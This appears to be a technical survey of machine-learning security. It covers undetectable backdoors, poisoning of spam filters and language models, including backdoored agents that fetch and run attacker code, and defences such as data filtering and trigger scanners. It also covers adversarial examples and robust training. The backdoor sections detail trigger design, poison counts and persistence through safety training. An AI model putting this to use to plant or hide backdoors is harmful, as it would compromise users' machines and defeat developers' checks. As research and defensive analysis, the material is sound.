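Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings even a careful buyer cannot detect tampering by inspecting a finished model, though much practical advice assumes they can. In their scenario, a client hires a company to train a classifier, and the company returns one that performs as well as an honest classifier but contains a backdoor. The backdoor lets the company get the answer it wants by slightly changing almost any input. "Undetectable" means that no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any feasible algorithm. The paper gives two main constructions, which differ in how much the tester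 can see.

In the black-box case, where the tester sees only the model's answers, the construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anybody with the matching public key can check. The company adds a small component that checks whether the least important digits of the input contain a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the component returns the answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it returns the original model's answer.

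A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. With a signature scheme of ordinary strength, a tester who made a trillion queries would have a negligible chance of doing so. The backdoor therefore doesn't change held-out scores or the results of any other feasible test that relies on queries. Even someone who has collected a few triggered inputs cannot produce a new one without the key. However, someone who reads the model's code or parameters may notice the machinery for checking signatures.

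The white-box construction removes that weakness, but for far fewer models. Here the tester has the complete description of the model, including every parameter, and the training data as well. The proof covers classifiers that use random Fourier features, an established technique in which the trainer draws the first layer at random, leaves it fixed and trains only the layer on top. Each unit in the first layer computes

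$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is a list of random numbers, normally from a Gaussian distribution, and $b_i$ is a random offset. The dishonest company runs the training algorithm exactly as specified and tampers only with the random numbers. It picks a secret vector $v$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot v$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The classifier's total reverses sign too, and so does its decision.

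To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the doctored random numbers from genuine Gaussian ones without knowing $v$. That amounts to solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of random units of the kind common in deep learning. For deep networks that learn all their layers by gradient descent, including today's language models, they proved only the black-box result, not the white-box one.

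The white-box construction also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. A backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near almost every input, but no feasible test can distinguish it from an honest one, which may be robust. So if the assumptions hold, no feasible general test can reliably approve robust models and reject fragile ones for these classifiers. Levine and Feizi's certificates avoid this problem because the defender does the training and knows how the partitions and votes were produced.

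A client can defend against backdoors by training the model in-house. A client who must outsource can supply the random numbers, or demand a cryptographic proof that the company drew them from a trusted source and followed the agreed procedure. Either step prevents the white-box backdoor, because the company plants it by corrupting only the random numbers, but the proofs take a lot of computation for large models. When using the model, the client can also add noise to many copies of each input and average the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the trigger is small compared with the noise and the model still answers correctly on noisy inputs that have no trigger. Further training by the client is less dependable, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build backdoors that survive it.

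These theorems apply to an attacker who controls the training process or edits the finished model. They do not show that backdoors are undetectable when planted by a much weaker attacker, who can only add documents to the training set. They also do not rule out tests that catch careless attackers. A buyer who downloads a model from a stranger faces the stronger attacker, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

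## Controlled experiments on poisoned training data

Since the 2000s, researchers have measured how much harm an attacker can do just by adding examples to a training set. For most of that time, they described the attacker's power as the percentage of the training data that was poisoned. Experiments on language models since 2025 suggest that, for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples is often a better measure.

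### Why researchers used percentages

Nelson and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes by training it on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus planted messages each containing 90,000 words common in online newsgroups. With 101 planted messages, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Counting messages understates the size of the attack because each planted message was so long. At 204 messages, or 2%, the planted mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail and made up about 86% of the text.

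The filter's scoring rule shows why a percentage suits this attack. SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word $w$:

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose "invoice" appears in 2% of legitimate mail and 0.2% of spam. Its score is 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. After the 101 attack messages, the word appears in about 2.2% of spam, and its score rises to 0.52, which is useless as evidence either way. If the provider had ten times as much ordinary mail, the same 101 messages would raise the score only to 0.17, and the spammer would need about 1,010 messages to raise it to 0.52.

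Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that one carefully made training example can substantially raise a classifier's error. They used a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, and trained it on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. In their example runs, adding this one image to the training set raised the error on test images from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without the adjustments did much less damage. The error grew steadily as attack images made up a larger percentage of the training set.

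One image in 101 is just under 1% of the data. Under Kearns and Li's limit, an attacker with that share can force an error of only about 1% on the best possible learner, so most of the damage probably came from this algorithm's weaknesses. The attacker was also assumed to know the entire training set, which Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic.

In both experiments, planted and honest examples influence the same parameters, and the attacker succeeds by raising the ordinary error rate. More honest data weakens the influence of a fixed number of planted examples. The percentage of planted examples also corresponds to the $\eta$ of the theory and lets researchers compare a training set of 100 images with one of 10,000 messages.

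### 250 documents in models of very different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a language model should be measured as a percentage of its training data. They mainly studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. Earlier experiments had let the attacker poison a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. If attackers needed that many, the growth of training sets would protect the largest models.

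The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing efficiently. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

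Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 250 documents were enough for it to work at every size.

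| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Increase in perplexity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. In the largest run, that is

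$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016$$

or about one token in 620,000. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest and largest models in the table, and the attack did not get weaker. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference. The backdoor appeared once a model had read somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

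In an experiment that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from a version saved halfway through. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate directly, from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

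How the poisoned examples were grouped mattered somewhat. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once after each batch. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments, so 20 poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than 20 spread over several.

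The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell from 5–9% of the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

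A formula that they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the dependence on dataset size is. With $n$ examples in total, of which $p$ are poisoned, the success rate is roughly

$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{\,p}}$$

where $b$ is about 0.9. Setting this to 80% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)/\ln 1.25\big)}{\ln(1/b)}$$

When $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the numerator rises from 3.33 to 3.88. A dataset 100 times as large therefore takes only 17% more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

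The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a fixed training procedure. Making each parameter adjustment 16 times larger reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The pretraining result also covers only a simple, fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's best. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, noted that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. It isn't clear that 250 documents would be enough for those backdoors. The study also did not put its poisoned models through the full later training that a commercial model receives.

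### A backdoor that survives agent training

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and a more complete training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their models were agents, which means that a computer runs their output as commands. The backdoor was supposed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over the victim's machine.

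The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. The developer's later training, which contained no poison, consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's own staff might type during normal work. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

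| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works favours the attacker, but it is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day. A 92.7% success rate by this measure is compatible with a rate as low as 8% for a single attempt. The attack worked equally well on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

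These results come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations were much less effective, reaching 3.2% with file paths and 0.0% with the rare string at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations overwrites a learned way of responding but not a stated "fact". If so, filters that look for suspicious transcripts would miss the more effective poisoned documents.

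The later training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

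Hu and colleagues also tested lower poison rates, using only the rare string and one training run per rate. In these runs, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The increase at the lowest rate is probably noise. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, but the backdoor rarely worked, which supports Anthropic's caution about complex behaviours.

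This experiment cannot show whether the count or the rate matters for such an attack, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens and the two changed together. The results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable when the training data stay the same, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, reported that poisoned datasets for training after pretraining and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can also lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Someone who supplies a checkpoint can edit its parameters directly, so the number of poisoned examples does not measure that person's power over the model.

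### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthened a poisoning attack. Adding clean data should weaken an attack if its strength depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, or leave it unchanged if its strength depends on their number.

Their main experiment relies on an earlier discovery that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users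 with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tested.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Behaviour tested | Poison without contrasting data | With contrasting clean data |
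|---|---|---|
| Answers in German when a prompt names Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like a nineteenth-century person when a prompt names Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers under instructions that encourage gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifies other digits as 7 if they carry a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The language-model results in the table are for Qwen3-8B. The last row comes from a small image classifier, which suggests the effect is not limited to language models. The misalignment experiment kept the training set at 970 examples, and replacing four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers.

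Clarke and colleagues think the clean data resolve an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so these examples alone don't show which one goes with German. By default, the model associates German with the task, so it doesn't use German for ordinary questions, which don't involve that task. Clean examples show the same task without the name or German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

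They express this in a simple regression model. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how difficult it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%. Unrelated clean examples have $q=0$ and leave $L$ at 3%.

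The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. At 50 poisoned examples, $L$ is again about 3%, even with 100,000 matching clean ones. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples with that much clean data. When matching clean data are plentiful, the last term in the denominator nearly vanishes, so $L$ depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, $n_p$, rather than the poisoning rate.

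Clarke and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. It does not account for Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples. The training algorithm also mattered. When they trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of a more adaptive method, it never answered the trigger in German. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two fairly small models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

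### Filtering the data

Nelson and colleagues tested an early defense that screens each training message by its effect on a spam filter's accuracy. They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared how well the two versions classified 50 others. Adding an attack message stuffed with dictionary words reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones.

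The same filter could not distinguish ordinary spam from messages planted to affect a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid. A spammer who sent 300 of these messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases. The filter missed them because they harm only a future email, which is not among the 50 used for checking. A backdoor should escape this kind of test for the same reason.

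Filtering training data by content can also fail. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that harmful data had passed safety screening. Clarke and colleagues found in their experiments that data can be harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another, so a developer who tests a supplier's dataset on its own may find nothing.

A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document to prevent a backdoor. If an attacker plants 2,500 gibberish documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to backdoor the models in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The same filter would, however, prevent most of the damage to a model's average quality.

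The rarity of poisoned documents is a smaller obstacle to automatic filtering than to manual review. A developer whose filter wrongly discards one clean document in a thousand loses only 0.1% of the corpus. In a corpus of 260 million documents, however, the filter would discard about 260,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, which is too many to check by hand.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This is true of any one training run, but it is less reassuring if attackers can test their documents in advance against publicly known filters.

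### Training on clean data afterwards

Training on clean data after the poisoning can remove a backdoor, but the results vary widely. In one of the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 further clean examples. Further pretraining on clean data weakened the Pythia model's German backdoor much more slowly. How fast it faded also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every mixing method had produced a backdoor that worked almost perfectly at first.

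Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 cut it to almost zero. The defender needed to know roughly what the backdoor would do, but not what triggered it.

That may be why the clean training in the experiment by Hu and colleagues had so little effect on the backdoor. It taught the agent to follow instructions and use a command line, and included preferences for safe answers, but did not target the malicious command. Developers cannot rely on general-purpose training to remove a backdoor it does not target.

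### Looking for backdoors in the finished model

In 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. It prompts the model to reproduce memorised training data, looks for recurring fragments, and tests which ones affect the model's behaviour and internal activity as a trigger would. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

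The scanner has more trouble with varied behaviour and less distinctive triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a backdoor whose trigger was a topic, obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger might cause similar difficulty, since it is a pattern and not a fixed string.

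Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers of this activity that, in deliberately backdoored models, had a more than 99% probability of ranking a triggered case above an ordinary one. It warns that an attacker who knows about such a classifier might train a backdoor to avoid it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and switching off certain features suppressed the backdoor. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so finding a backdoor did not necessarily show how to disable it. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, which a real defender would not.

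Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdoors made by editing fewer than ten neurons and reports that frontier AI agents can identify the unusual edits. Data poisoning changes parameters through ordinary training and does not necessarily concentrate the changes in a few neurons, so this result may not apply to it.

### When to count examples and when to use a rate

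Whether the rate or the count of poisoned examples better measures an attacker's power seems to depend on whether clean data contradict the attacker on the inputs that matter. Words like "invoice" are common in honest mail, and every honest message that contains one moves the word's score back towards the right value. The spammer has to outweigh those messages, so the rate is the better measure. A rare trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so even billions of additional clean tokens do little to correct what the model has learned about it. The attacker then needs only enough examples to teach the behaviour once, which makes the count the better measure.

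Some backdoors nevertheless depend on the poison rate. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on preference data, the human judgements used to train chatbots, in which poison rates below about 5% failed to produce a backdoor that worked for all requests. In their own German experiments, adding still more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. This threshold is not general, because the attack succeeded in the largest run by Souly and colleagues with only one poisoned document per billion tokens, far below one per batch. The difference is probably that the documents in that run showed the gibberish openly, while the number lists carried only a faint signal.

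Either measure also depends on whether it counts documents or words. Nelson and colleagues' spammer controlled 2% of the messages but 86% of the words. Anthropic points out that someone who can guarantee that one web page is included can make that page longer. It is unclear whether one very long page would work as well as 250 short ones, because models seem to need several separate adjustments to learn a backdoor.

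For developers who train on web text, it is safest to assume that a larger corpus doesn't protect against a simple backdoor, and that an attacker can plant one with a few hundred documents in the training set. Backdoors that trigger dangerous actions appear to require more poisoned data, but no pretraining experiment has yet tested them by varying the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the data. The percentage of poisoned messages is still a useful measure for a mail provider concerned about a spam filter's overall accuracy, because collecting more legitimate mail forces a spammer to send more poisoned messages to have the same effect.

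## Controlled experiments on adversarial examples

An attacker who cannot change the training data may still be able to choose the model's inputs. Most experiments on this kind of attack use photographs, because a photograph consists of thousands of numbers that an attacker can change slightly without altering what a person sees. Researchers have used much the same experimental design since 2014.

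### How the experiment works

The experimenter keeps a trained model's parameters fixed and limits how far each test image may change. A program then searches for the permitted change to each image that raises the model's loss the most. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after these changes.

The usual limit applies to every number in the image separately. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, then

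$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values. The standard limit allows an attacker to change each one by up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$ of the full range, so a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108.

A model is robust on an image only if no permitted change causes a mistake. Nobody can test every change, because with 17 options for each of the image's 3,072 values, the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better search may lower it, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

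The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, the single step that follows from the linear argument. Write $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. The altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ lists the slope of the loss for each brightness value. In a neural network, unlike a linear classifier, these slopes change along the way. A stronger search, projected gradient descent, takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

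$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_\theta(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns any value past the limit to the limit. With steps of 2/255, a value that starts at 100 and always moves up reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. Other values may reverse direction when their slope changes sign.

### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

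In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the networks misclassified them. In the handwritten-digit results reported in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 left it at 51%. Battista Biggio and others had published a similar gradient-based attack earlier in 2013, as Goodfellow acknowledged in a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*.

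Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave the linear argument, showed that a single step was often enough. They set $\varepsilon = 0.25$ for images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. People can still easily read digits altered this much, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, another network misclassified 87.15% of the images altered with a limit of 0.1. That limit is hard to compare with later ones because the researchers had rescaled the pixels.

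As a defense, Goodfellow and his colleagues also trained the network on equal parts clean and altered digits, making new alterations as the network changed. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the rate was still 86.2%. Training on altered digits also made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary ones. But the network had learned to resist one particular method of finding alterations, and Goodfellow later noted that attacks using more computation could defeat it.

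### Training on the worst case

Madry and colleagues (2018) used the stronger search during training. Their version of adversarial training looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The method replaces the ordinary average loss with an average of worst-case losses. For each batch of images, the program runs projected gradient descent to carry out the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, which is the defender's outer minimisation. With ten search steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

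Most progress since then has come from more data and larger networks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The last row comes from the 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. The other rows come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of April 2026.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
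|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Larger transformer network, trained for longer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 27 percentage points between 2018 and 2023, and by about four more in the next two years. The best of these networks still misclassifies a quarter of the images after changes that would not mislead a person.

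### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks rarely mention how well an ordinary network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models. The 98 trained for the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 averaged 87.49% accuracy on ordinary images, 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and 12 points below the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%. The first comparison is fairer because it leaves out gains that have nothing to do with robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are closer to the best ordinary network, at 5.9 points below it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the average gap against the same design was 8.5 points, even though the limit there is only half as large.

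Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attackers show up. Goodfellow suggested comparing models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the ordinary network fails on all of those, and the robust one has robust accuracy $R$ but loses $L$ on clean inputs. If all mistakes are equally costly, the robust network is better when

$$q > \frac{L}{L+R}$$

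The leaderboard's best network is 1.1 points less accurate on unattacked inputs than the ordinary network on the same list, so its overall accuracy is higher once attackers send more than about 1.5% of the inputs. Against an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy, the threshold is about 7%. A photo-sorting service probably sees far fewer attacks than that. Mistakes are not equally serious in face recognition at a locked door, where letting in one intruder may be worse than making many employees try twice.

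### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation than adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, while adversarial training held up.

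The seven defences had made the gradient search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to one of 16 levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow. But there are still images that fool the network, and they are as close to the original as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if there were no rounding, change the image accordingly, and check the result on the real system. If a defence makes random choices instead, the attacker can average the slopes over many of them. Goodfellow described one warning sign in his lecture, which is that a defence stops gradient attacks but not adversarial examples made on a different model.

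Goodfellow explained the difference by who moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender does, the defender can train on their examples and usually wins. Defence becomes extremely difficult when attackers can study the published system before choosing a method. Most deployed systems are in this second position, so a defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Carlini and others recommended this in a 2019 checklist, along with using a variety of attacks and proving that each search ran until it stopped improving.

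Adaptive attacks take skill and are hard to standardise, so most researchers start with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two of them are improved versions of projected gradient descent. A third searches for the point nearest the input at which the classification changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, they often found the published robustness overstated by more than ten points.

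A fixed set of searches can still miss a weakness that is peculiar to one defence. RobustBench lists three networks to which researchers had added a new component on top of adversarial training:

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leaderboard's best network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
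| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under attacks that took account of it, each made the network 0.6 to 2.4 points less robust. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or on running an optimisation for each input, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources.

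Researchers who re-tested defences for language models in 2025 and 2026 found much the same thing.

### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the small changes that fool otherwise accurate networks carry real information. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the category, and many of these patterns are easy to disturb. An ordinary network uses them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

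They tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for every photograph, choosing the new category at random, so the labels had no connection to what a person sees in the images. Then they trained a new network on these images alone. It classified about 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned to do this from the small changes. In the reverse experiment, they built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network.

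These experiments are strong evidence because they manipulate the supposed cause. They show that fragile, predictive features exist and that networks rely on them, but not that every adversarial example works this way.

### Oversized categories

Salvatore and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in March 2026. They asked which images a network confidently places in a category, including images that no camera would ever produce. For a category $c$, they defined the set

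$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

where $D$ is the number of brightness values and $p(c\mid x)$ is the network's confidence. To sample from this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until confidence passed 90%. Then they measured how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the measure is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

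which equals $k$ when the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others.

Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one category score about 10. The set of images that an ordinary network assigns to that category scores about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and nearly all of them look like noise to a person. If the "cat" set fills almost the whole space of images, a picture of a truck is never far from something the network would call a cat. CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, showed the same pattern. Its set for a string of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

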